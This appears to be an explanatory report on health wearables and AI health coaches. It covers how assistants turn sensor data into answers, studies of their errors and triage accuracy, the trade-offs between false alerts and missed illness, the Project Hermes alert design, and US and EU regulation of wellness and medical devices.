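| Google Health Coach | Fitbit and Pixel Watch data, US medical records, location and weather | Messages in the morning, after workouts and in the evening |
| Copilot Health | More than 50 wearables, US medical records, lab results | Cards that appear when the user opens it |
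| Apple's study app | Whatever health data the participant shares | Occasional surveys, but no health messages that Apple has described |

Amazon's health service One Medical launched an AI assistant in January 2026 that answers questions, books appointments and manages medications, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights*. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data*, also counts Anthropic among the competitors.

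An unasked message about a reading is an alert, even if its tone is friendly. On the schedule that Google describes, a wearer could get a morning message and an evening recap every day, or more than 700 alerts a year, not counting workouts. Very few would be as frightening as a warning about an irregular pulse. Copilot's cards are easier to avoid because people see them only when they open the app and can dismiss them. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) confirms that ChatGPT may send an update about a new trend, but it doesn't define a trend or limit how many updates a person can get.

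ChatGPT can also use health data in conversations about other things, such as choosing a restaurant. OpenAI made this change because more than 70 percent of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health area. At launch, ChatGPT by default asked permission each time before using connected data. By late November, the default allowed it to read the data without asking.

### How the assistant produces an answer

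These assistants run on a language model, software that generates text by predicting what should follow its input. The model cannot measure the wearer's body itself, so it depends on what other software puts into that input.

In the simplest design, the software summarises recent readings and adds the summary to the model's instructions. *Designing Mobile and Wearable Sensor-Fused Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing* (Lee, Fonseca and Akhtar, 2026) teaches this method in a tutorial with simulated wearables. An ordinary chatbot would give generic advice to a user who types "I feel tired lately". With the summary, the model also has her average sleep time, which is 5 hours and 48 minutes.

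Google's coach does more work before it answers. Patel and Thng (2025), in *How we are building the personal health coach*, use the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" as an example. The coach divides the work among agents, which are language models with instructions and tools for particular jobs:

1. A conversation agent works out what the user wants to know and gathers context, including earlier chats.
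2. A data agent checks that there are enough recent readings and chooses which measures to use.
3. The data agent compares nights after exercise with other nights, writing and running code if necessary. It sets the result against the user's personal baseline and against figures for other people.
4. The conversation agent turns the result into an answer, with help from a fitness agent if the user wants a training plan.

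The assistant may also explain alerts produced by other software. *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) describes software that estimates trends in blood pressure and insulin resistance from a watch's sensors. It gives the wearer a monthly summary and sends a notification if something needs attention, which an AI coach then helps interpret. If the software estimates a rise in blood pressure that didn't happen, the coach may still give a clear and sensible explanation for it.

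### Where errors enter

Some errors are already in the input. If a loose strap makes Tuesday's pulse reading too high, the daily average will also be too high, with no sign of the cause. Medical records also go out of date, and OpenAI warns that a medication can stay on a user's list after she has stopped taking it. If she stops taking a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, her pulse should rise, but an assistant using the old list may attribute the rise to something else.

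Even with good data, language models make many mistakes. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 real people, each with up to 500 days of wearable readings. Every question had ten options, so random guessing would score 10 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 72.9 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 60.2 percent, and the weakest model scored 19.6 percent.

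Much of the difficulty was in the calculations. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 63.5 percent of the questions about health interpretation, but only 45 percent of those that required calculations from the readings. When it could run code, its score on the calculation questions rose to 72.9 percent. This supports Google's decision to let its data agent run code.

Some models also relied on general knowledge instead of the person's own readings. GPT-5.4 scored 63 percent when judging how strongly two obviously related measures, such as steps and calories burned, moved together. It scored 15 percent on equally strong relationships that it had to judge from the individual's data, such as the one between resting heart rate and stress. A user could easily mistake a general fact about stress and the heart for a discovery about herself.

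The format of the data can also change an assistant's answers. GPT-5.4 scored 51.2 percent when it received the readings as text and 36.6 percent when it received them as charts. Switching between text layouts made little difference. Lee and colleagues used a setting that minimises random variation in the models' answers, so their results don't show how often an assistant would contradict itself if someone asked the same question twice.

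Newer models have replaced the ones in this test and probably do better. Mike Merrill and colleagues (2026) had already reported 84 percent accuracy on numerical questions for an assistant that could run code, but they used simulated data, and the questions mostly involved finding and combining readings. Multiple-choice tests also can't detect unsupported remarks, a common kind of error, because the model only picks an option.

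*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often language models go beyond the evidence when they explain sensor data. The researchers had three small models write 14,922 explanations of days when US college students had slept, moved or felt differently from usual. An AI judge, which the researchers checked against human ratings, scored each explanation on 16 ways of going beyond the evidence. When the models had few instructions, the average explanation did so in slightly more than two ways.

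The models usually described the unusual day correctly but then attributed it to something like stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. More data didn't reliably help. In the dataset with the most detail about students' academic lives, the models' scores stayed flat as the researchers supplied more context. A deadline can be a plausible explanation for a bad night's sleep even when the student wasn't worried about it.

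Telling the models to stay within the evidence reduced the problem by about 60 percent for GPT-5-nano, but by only 6 to 18 percent for Qwen. The companies' main assistants use stronger models, so their rates may be lower. Still, these errors are hard for users to catch. Someone who spent the day in bed will notice a wrong step count, but can't easily check whether stress made her sleep badly.

### A resting heart rate five beats above baseline

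Suppose a woman's resting heart rate has averaged 58 over the past 28 days, and today it is 63. Whether that is unusual depends on how much her heart rate normally varies. One way to measure this is

*z* = (today's reading − average) / standard deviation

To mark answers to some of their questions, Lee and colleagues counted a resting heart rate as elevated if *z* was at least 1.5, which was not meant as a medical threshold. If her standard deviation is 4 beats, *z* is 1.25 and the reading doesn't count as elevated. If it is 2 beats, *z* is 2.5 and the reading does count. Assuming her readings follow a bell curve, she will have one at least this high about three days a month in the first case and about twice a year in the second.

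In the first case, a helpful reply might be: "Your resting heart rate is 63 today. It's usually about 58, but it gets this high around three days a month. Alcohol, poor sleep or the start of a cold can all do this, and I can't tell from your data whether any of them did. You don't need to keep checking it today. Chest pain, fainting or trouble breathing needs urgent help whatever your watch shows."

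A harmful reply might be: "Your resting heart rate is up 9 percent because stress is straining your heart. Your recovery is impaired. Avoid exercise and check your pulse every hour." The 9 percent figure is correct, which makes the rest more convincing. But the data doesn't show that she is stressed or that her heart is under strain, and the advice to check every hour could start the cycle of worry and checking.

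The first reply could also be harmful if she had already said she was short of breath. She would then need advice about the symptom, and an explanation of normal variation could persuade her to stay at home.

### Less worry, or more

An assistant can reduce worry by combining alerts. A cold might raise someone's pulse, breathing rate and skin temperature and lower their heart rate variability. Four separate alerts could make these changes look like four problems. An assistant could instead send one message saying that the changes happened together, that a mild infection is one possible cause, and that the person can see how they feel tomorrow.

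An AI assistant can also report too much. A coach that sends a message every morning has to fill it with something, and if it tracks ten measures, one will often be slightly outside its usual range. Without the coach, the wearer might never have noticed that her breathing rate had gone from 14 to 15 breaths per minute.

The tutorial by Lee, Fonseca and Akhtar recommends gentle wording, such as "Today looks a little lighter than usual for movement", followed by a question about what made activity harder. This is kinder than announcing a missed target, but someone who already feels judged by her watch may not want to explain to it why she was inactive. The tutorial presents a design and a checklist of risks, including false alarms and unnecessary anxiety, but has no results from users.

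Repeated requests for reassurance may be a bigger problem. A spouse eventually gets tired of being asked whether a pulse of 84 is normal, and the clinic closes at five, but an assistant will answer the same question repeatedly at any hour. The AF patient who recorded 916 ECGs also made many phone calls. An assistant could have taken some of them, which would have helped the clinic but might have made it easier for her to keep checking.

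The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated questions, as it does with repeated readings. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a healthy person to see a doctor 5 percent of the time. If she asks about the same reading 14 times and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51 percent. A worried person is likely to remember a false alarm better than the reassuring answers.

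A well-designed assistant might recognise that she is repeating a question, say that nothing has changed since the last answer, and ask what is worrying her. ChatGPT can save memories from health conversations if the user has memory turned on, so it could in principle notice a pattern over several days. Those memories could also lead it to bring up her heart when she hasn't asked.

### Advice on when to see a doctor

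*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes a research system that combines wearable data with medical records. The paper sorts users' questions into four groups: general health knowledge, their own data, wellness advice and symptoms. Mistakes about symptoms are usually the most dangerous, because they can send a healthy person to hospital or keep a sick one at home.

The first version of ChatGPT Health often misjudged how urgently people needed care, in both directions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 cases written by doctors, varying the details to get 960 responses. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies, although it recognised textbook ones such as strokes. In about 65 percent of the cases that needed no urgent care, it told people to get help sooner than necessary. Making it more cautious, with no other change,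 would have reduced the first kind of error but increased the second. OpenAI has since moved to newer models, so these results may no longer describe the product.

Tests based on written cases also don't measure how hard it is for people to talk to a chatbot. In an Oxford study, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people invented medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or their usual sources. The chatbots alone identified the relevant conditions nearly 95 percent of the time. People using them identified the conditions less than 35 percent of the time, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), and did no better than people without a chatbot. Some chatbot users left out important details, and others missed the right suggestion among several.

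Neither study gave the AI wearable data. This data could supply details the user forgets to mention, such as a week of high pulse readings. It could also make false reassurance more convincing, for example when a man with chest pain has a normal pulse.

The companies also test their assistants, but their published findings are hard to compare with these results. Patel and Thng report more than a million human annotations and 100,000 hours of evaluation for Google's coach, but they don't give an error rate. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult health tasks, without giving separate rates for false alarms and false reassurance.

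### Help that arrives unasked

A chatbot can reduce anxiety when its developers build it as a treatment. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a therapy chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, anxiety symptoms had fallen by an average of 31 percent among Therabot users with an anxiety disorder, a larger improvement than among people on the waiting list. Therabot didn't interpret wearable data, and the researchers monitored its conversations for safety. People on a waiting list also know they aren't getting treatment, which can make a treatment look better than it is.

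Some researchers want software to notice distress and offer help before the person asks, which could help someone who is too upset to reach out. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa prototype that infers a person's emotional state from heart rate variability, tone of voice and written text. The study involved 24 people, which is enough to find out whether the system basically works but too few to measure rare harms.

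False alerts are likely to be a problem here too. Suppose such a system checks once an hour for 16 hours a day, and its user is distressed in one hour out of 20. If it detects 80 percent of the distressed hours and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it will flag 4 distressed hours and 9.5 ordinary ones in every 100. Only 30 percent of its offers of help would be correct, and the user would get about three unnecessary ones every two days. (These accuracy figures are invented and don't come from UbiMyTherapist.)

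An unnecessary offer of emotional support is also more personal than a false alert about a pulse. A woman who has just climbed the stairs may be amused or irritated to see an offer of support on her phone. If she has had panic attacks, she may start to wonder whether another is coming.

### The Apple Health AI Usage Study

Apple began a much larger study on November 15, 2026, and plans to enroll up to 200,000 Americans aged 21 or over who have an iPhone 15 Pro or a newer compatible model. Participants can ask everyday health questions in an app that Apple developed with OpenEvidence, whose AI many clinicians use. The answers include links to medical research. Participants decide whether to share data such as resting heart rate, sleep and lab results. The app is also designed to detect concerning questions and can suggest contacting a healthcare provider.

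The study will examine whether people trust and understand the answers, how good the answers are, and what people do afterwards. Apple also wants to know whether personal data makes the answers more relevant. But participants choose whether to share their data, and those who do may be more interested in or worried about their health than those who don't. Randomly deciding when the app uses the shared data would give a fairer comparison.

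Apple's announcement doesn't mention measuring anxiety or including a group without the assistant. Among 200,000 participants, a harm that affected one in 1,000 would reach about 200 people, so the study could detect problems that smaller ones would miss. But without a comparison group, it would be hard to tell how many of those 200 would have become just as anxious anyway.

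## How can alerts be reduced without missing illness?

A maker can always cut alerts by setting a stricter threshold, but the monitor then misses more illness. To cut false alerts without missing many more cases, the software needs extra information, such as a repeat reading, a second sensor or the wearer's answer to a question. Makers can also change how and when people hear about a finding without changing what the monitor detects. Hospital studies support several of these measures, but much less evidence comes from people who wear monitors at home.

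### The price of a stricter threshold

The table shows one detector at three thresholds. The numbers are invented, for 1,000 people of whom 100 have the condition.

| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 90 | 10 | 180 | 33% |
| Middle | 68 | 32 | 45 | 60% |
| Strict | 42 | 58 | 9 | 82% |

Going from the loose threshold to the middle one avoids 135 false alerts but misses 22 more cases, or about six false alerts avoided per extra missed case. Going from the middle threshold to the strict one avoids only 36 more false alerts and misses another 26 cases, or about 1.4 false alerts avoided per extra missed case. If catching one more case is worth three false alerts, the middle threshold is the best of the three. The loose threshold might be best for a condition that can kill within hours.

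Apple's hypertension alert is towards the strict end. According to Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, the goals set before the trial were a sensitivity of 30 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. Among adults under 30, of whom about 14 percent have undiagnosed hypertension, an alert that only just met both goals would be wrong two times out of three. Apple's alert did better than that. Apple reports that it was also less likely to miss more serious cases, missing 46 percent of people with stage 2 hypertension, who need treatment more urgently, compared with 70 percent of those with stage 1.

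When a disease is rare, most alerts are false even with a very strict threshold. The FDA compared Apple's feature with Viz HCM, hospital software that checks ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickened heart muscle). Viz HCM has a specificity of 99.1 percent, but if two people in 1,000 have the disease, only about 14 percent of its alerts are correct. It also misses nearly a third of cases.

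### Waiting, or asking another sensor

A monitoring system can avoid alerts caused by a cough or a jolt by waiting to see whether a change lasts. Matthias Görges and colleagues (2009) observed 1,214 alarms in an intensive care unit. Staff ignored 41 percent, and another 36 percent led to no useful action. The researchers calculated from their records that a 14-second delay before each alarm would remove half of these unhelpful alarms, and a 19-second delay two-thirds. They didn't test the delays on patients. A hospital would want to exempt alarms for a stopped heart from any delay.

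Watches wait much longer before alerting, so they miss more episodes. A watch that needs an hour of irregular readings can't report a 20-minute episode of atrial fibrillation. Waiting also does little to prevent false alerts with persistent causes, such as frequent premature beats.

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Anton Aboukhalil and colleagues (2008) tested software that checked ECG alarms against blood pressure measured inside an artery, using 5,386 critical heart-rhythm alarms from 447 intensive-care patients. A loose chest electrode can make the ECG go flat, but if the heart has stopped, the pressure wave disappears too. The software removed about 60 percent of false alarms overall and 93.5 percent of false alarms for a stopped heart. It also suppressed 9.4 percent of true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but no true alarms of other types.

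People at home don't have a pressure line in an artery to check an alert against, and two sensors in the same watch can fail together when the strap is loose. The practical second sensor is usually a separate device, such as a blood pressure cuff, or a watch ECG that the wearer has to start. Either one adds a task, and the alert stays unconfirmed if the wearer skips it.

### AI filters and human reviewers

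A filter is a second piece of software that examines each alert before anyone sees it. Medtronic, which makes heart recorders that sit under the skin, reported in 2021 that its AI filter removed 74.1 percent of false AF alerts and kept 99.3 percent of true ones. For pauses in the heartbeat, it removed 97.4 percent of false alerts and kept all the true ones in the test. If a clinic had 60 false and 40 true AF alerts a week, the filter would leave about 16 false ones a week and remove a true one every three or four weeks.

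These are the company's own figures, but the trade-off between reducing alerts and losing true ones is clearly much better than a stricter threshold would give. How much a lost alert matters depends on the patient. Someone with AF every week will trigger another alert, but a patient who faints once a year may have only one long pause for the recorder to detect. A filter also can't recover anything the recorder missed.

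Having a clinician check an alert before the patient hears of it can spare the patient a false alarm, but it takes staff time and delays the alert. EQUAL's nurses reviewed recordings within 24 hours, which is soon enough for AF without symptoms but too late for low blood sugar overnight. EQUAL didn't compare reviewed alerts with unreviewed ones, so its results don't show how much worry the review prevented.

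### Fewer interruptions from the same findings

Ranking alerts by urgency lets people save their attention for the serious ones. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same information about drug interactions. One ranked its warnings by severity and the other showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29 percent of warnings at the centre with ranking and 10 percent at the other. At the centre with ranking, they accepted all of the most severe warnings, but only because the software blocked overrides. The moderately severe warnings are a fairer test, and the acceptance rates for those were also 29 and 10 percent. The two centres may have differed in other ways. An alert ranked too low could also go unread.

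A summary can gather minor findings into one message. For two weeks, 237 people in an experiment by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) received their phone notifications as usual, in batches, or not at all. Those who got three batches a day felt more attentive and in a better mood than those who got notifications as usual. People who got none felt more anxious and worried about missing something. This suggests that turning off every health alert could make some people more anxious, although ordinary phone notifications are a poor guide to how people respond to health alerts.

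Batching alerts into a summary delays them by hours or days, so it suits a small rise in breathing rate but not a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The summary still needs a threshold for including a reading. Otherwise, a healthy person whose ring tracks ten measures will find several unusual readings in it most weeks.

A daily limit is the simplest way to prevent too many alerts, but it works only if alerts are ranked and urgent ones are exempt. Otherwise, if a reminder to stand up uses the day's only slot at 9 a.m., an atrial fibrillation alert at noon has to wait. Muting repeated alerts can also block important ones. In Tuttle's sepsis study, early false alerts silenced later true ones.

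Software can also learn when a person tends to respond. Varun Mishra and colleagues (2021) tested this with 83 users of an app that encourages walking. Choosing moments with a trained model raised responses by up to 40 percent compared with random moments. Responses to such prompts can fade, however, as they did in HeartSteps. Learning from responses would also be dangerous for urgent alerts, because the software would have sent fewer alarms to the woman in Meng's study who couldn't hear her glucose alarms.

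### Project Hermes, a design that asks first

*Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes software that questions the wearer before deciding whether to send an alert. A 34-year-old woman with migraine tried it for 60 days. Her fitness tracker's data produced a signal when her heart rate variability was far below her baseline, she had slept badly, or she had reported high stress. Of the 47 signals, 18 preceded a migraine.

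After each signal, the software estimated the chance that a migraine was coming. It sent an alert if the chance was above 70 percent, sent nothing if it was below 20 percent, and asked a question if it was in between. After each answer, the software multiplied the odds by a likelihood ratio from a fixed list. A language model worded the questions but did not determine their medical content.

One morning the estimated chance of a migraine began at 45 percent, or odds of 0.82. She had seen no blind spots or zigzag patterns, which halved the odds to 0.41 (29 percent). Light was bothering her, which multiplied the odds by 3.2, to 1.31 (57 percent). Then she reported a mild throbbing in her left temple, which multiplied them by 4.1, to 5.4 (84 percent). The alert arrived at 11:23 a.m., and she logged a migraine at 1:02 p.m.

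The threshold comes from weighing the two kinds of mistake. If a false alert has cost *F* and a missed migraine has cost *M*, an alert is worth sending when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *p* is the chance of a migraine. Chakraborty set *F* at 5 and *M* at 3, which gives 62.5 percent, and then raised the threshold to 70 for caution. If missing an illness were 20 times as bad as a false alert, the same formula would give about 5 percent. For something like a heart problem, Chakraborty would send cases that remain uncertain to a clinician.

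To limit the burden on users, the design also caps the questions they receive at five per signal, with at most one round starting in any 24 hours. Users can change the alert threshold, opt out for particular conditions, or ignore a question without penalty.

Chakraborty compared the design with three simpler ones, using the same woman's data:

| Design | Migraines caught, of 18 | False alerts | Questions per signal |
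| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert at every signal | 18 | 29 | 0 |
| Require low heart rate variability and bad sleep together | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Ask five fixed questions | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Hermes | 16 | 2 | 3.2 |

On these figures, Hermes gave by far the best balance between reducing false alerts and catching migraines. Requiring two signs to appear together cut false alerts almost as much but missed six migraines, compared with two for Hermes.

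However, the software sent the woman roughly 150 questions as push notifications. Like alerts, these were unrequested messages about her readings, so she got more than three times as many messages as she would have if the software had simply alerted her 47 times. She didn't seem to mind. She answered 78 percent of the questions and rated the burden 2.1 out of 7, although she said she sometimes just wanted a yes or no.

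One of the missed migraines shows how hard it can be to time questions. The signal came at 11:45 p.m., and she fell asleep after answering one of three questions. Chakraborty suggests saving non-urgent questions for the morning, but that would also have been too late for this migraine, which began at 6:30 a.m. while she was asleep.

The study is far too small to establish that Hermes works. With only 18 migraines, the share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 98 percent, and other people may have different warning signs or less patience. The paper's figures also conflict. The reduction in false positives is 34 percent in the abstract but 93 percent in the results. The results list 16 alerts, although 16 correct and two false ones make 18. More seriously, a breakdown by final confidence implies that about six migraines ended below 60 percent, where the software would not have sent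 an alert. If so, Hermes missed as many migraines as the two-sign rule did.

The alerts may also have told her little she didn't already know. In the example, her temple was already throbbing when the alert arrived, and the study counted a migraine as starting only when the pain reached three out of ten. Someone who has had migraines for years might recognize the early pain without software.

### Making monitoring feel less like supervision

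Reducing alerts won't help someone whose main problem is feeling watched, but sharing less data can. For example, a monitoring system could message an older man's daughter only if he hasn't moved by 10 a.m., instead of sending her a log of every trip to the bathroom. He would keep most of his privacy, but she might not notice that he had started getting up five times a night, which can be an early sign of illness.

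Hiding scores might help people who feel graded by them. In six experiments, Jordan Etkin (2016) found that measuring pleasant activities such as walking made people do more of them but enjoy them less. A watch could therefore keep checking for AF while hiding its sleep and readiness scores. People who respond well to targets would probably lose some motivation.

Planned breaks from monitoring are better than improvised ones. Taking the watch off every Sunday, rather than just before late nights, avoids distorting the wearer's baseline. The watch would miss about one in seven short episodes of atrial fibrillation, which is a reasonable trade-off for many healthy people. People who rely on a glucose alarm can't safely take such breaks from it.

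A patient and a clinic can also agree beforehand on what each alert means. After an ablation, for example, they might decide that a nurse will respond within two working days to recordings that come with symptoms, that a single fast pulse after climbing stairs needs no message, and that chest pain means calling an ambulance. They should set an end date too, perhaps 12 months if AF hasn't returned, so that monitoring doesn't continue by default.

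### Advice from medical bodies

The American Medical Association (AMA) gives similar advice in Berg's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*. Aliasgar Chittalia, an internist, tells patients not to panic at an alert but to consider whether they have symptoms and whether it has happened before. They should get care right away if alerts keep coming or one comes with chest pain, shortness of breath or fainting. Jonathan Martin, a psychiatrist, suggests lowering the standard goals, limiting notifications, and giving up the device if it becomes a problem.

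Most of this is sensible, but symptoms and repetition are weak guides to silent AF. Chittalia separately advises patients to report an abnormal rhythm such as AF to their doctor promptly. He also warns that sending data to a patient portal doesn't mean anyone is watching it. In a 2026 survey of more than 2,200 physicians in six countries, no more than 6 percent in any country said wearable data was fully integrated into their clinical work.

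AMA's *Here's how to make the most of patients' wearable data* recommends that doctors discuss false results with patients and settle which alerts will lead to action, partly to reduce anxiety. It also recommends giving little weight to manufacturers' composite scores until there is evidence that they are accurate. The American College of Cardiology tells clinicians to plan how they will collect and respond to watch data, and to use a continuous ECG monitor rather than a watch when someone needs to know about a problem immediately. University of Utah Health advises people to keep up ordinary cuff checks of their blood pressure whether or not their watch alerts them. US guidelines call for a check every year from age 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors.

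None of these bodies cites a trial of its advice. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by randomly assigning new watch owners to either the standard setup or a ten-minute conversation about what alerts mean, then comparing the two groups' anxiety, clinic visits and missed diagnoses.

### What regulators ask of makers

In the United States, the rules depend largely on what the maker says the product is for. Software that looks for signs of a particular disease usually needs FDA clearance. FDA's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) put irregular-pulse alerts in Class II, the middle risk category, with specific testing requirements. Apple's hypertension alert is in another Class II category, for heart software based on machine learning. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*,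 reported in September that the agency had set out rules for future tools of this kind.

The requirements mostly concern accuracy and understanding. According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws, makers of ECG apps sold directly to the public must report sensitivity and either specificity or positive predictive value. They must also show that users can interpret the result and know when to seek care. Apple ran eight usability studies while developing its hypertension alert, and its setup screens remind people that not everyone with hypertension will get an alert. However, people can understand an alert and still worry about it, and Apple's paper includes no measure of distress.

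Wellness products face far fewer demands. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, the agency doesn't intend to check whether low-risk products for fitness, sleep or stress meet its device rules. These products can even suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the range for wellness use, as long as the message meets four conditions:

- It doesn't name a disease.
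- It doesn't call the reading abnormal or diagnostic.
- It contains no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment advice.
- It isn't part of ongoing alerts or monitoring meant to manage a disease.

*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Covington, notes that all the revisions in the new guidance concern products that measure the body with sensors, particularly wearables. The four conditions could make some of these products' messages more worrying. A cleared alert such as "You may have hypertension, so check with a cuff" gives the wearer a possible cause and a next step. A wellness message such as "Your readings are outside the usual range and a professional evaluation may be helpful" leaves her to guess the cause. The cleared alert also comes with published error rates, which the wellness message may lack.

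The exemption covers some supervision by other people. One of the FDA's examples is an app that alerts the user, a healthcare provider or a family member to "unhealthy dietary activity". The agency doesn't consider that function a medical device.

Makers can move a product across the line by changing its claims or features. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reported that the wristband company Whoop changed its blood pressure feature enough to satisfy the wellness rules, and the FDA withdrew its warning. Some experts want closer scrutiny of such products. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* covers two papers in the medical journal JAMA that raise the possibility. Rules for AI health assistants are less settled. The FDA asked how it should approach generative AI in medical devices and received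 hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also exempts software meant only for lifestyle and wellbeing. Software that informs diagnosis or monitors the body for medical purposes generally needs assessment by an outside body before sale, and its makers must keep collecting safety information afterwards. Devices that monitor patients must have suitable alarms for situations that could lead to death or a serious decline in health, but the regulation sets no limit on false alarms.

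The international standard IEC 60601-1-8 requires makers of hospital monitors to rank alarms by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and to give each rank distinct sounds and lights. In the United States, the Joint Commission made alarm management a national safety goal in 2014. It asked hospitals to identify their most important alarms, decide who may change the settings, and train staff, which leaves them much of the work of reducing alarms.

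None of these rules specifically requires makers to measure how many alerts people get in ordinary use, or how much distress the alerts cause. European safety monitoring might pick up complaints, but someone who loses a night's sleep over a false alert probably won't file one. In the United States, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its harm-reporting rules for exempt wellness products. Makers could measure the burden, since the FDA's summary of Apple's hypertension alert already reports how many people without hypertension had no false alerts across repeated assessments. They could add a short anxiety questionnaire to the same kind of study.
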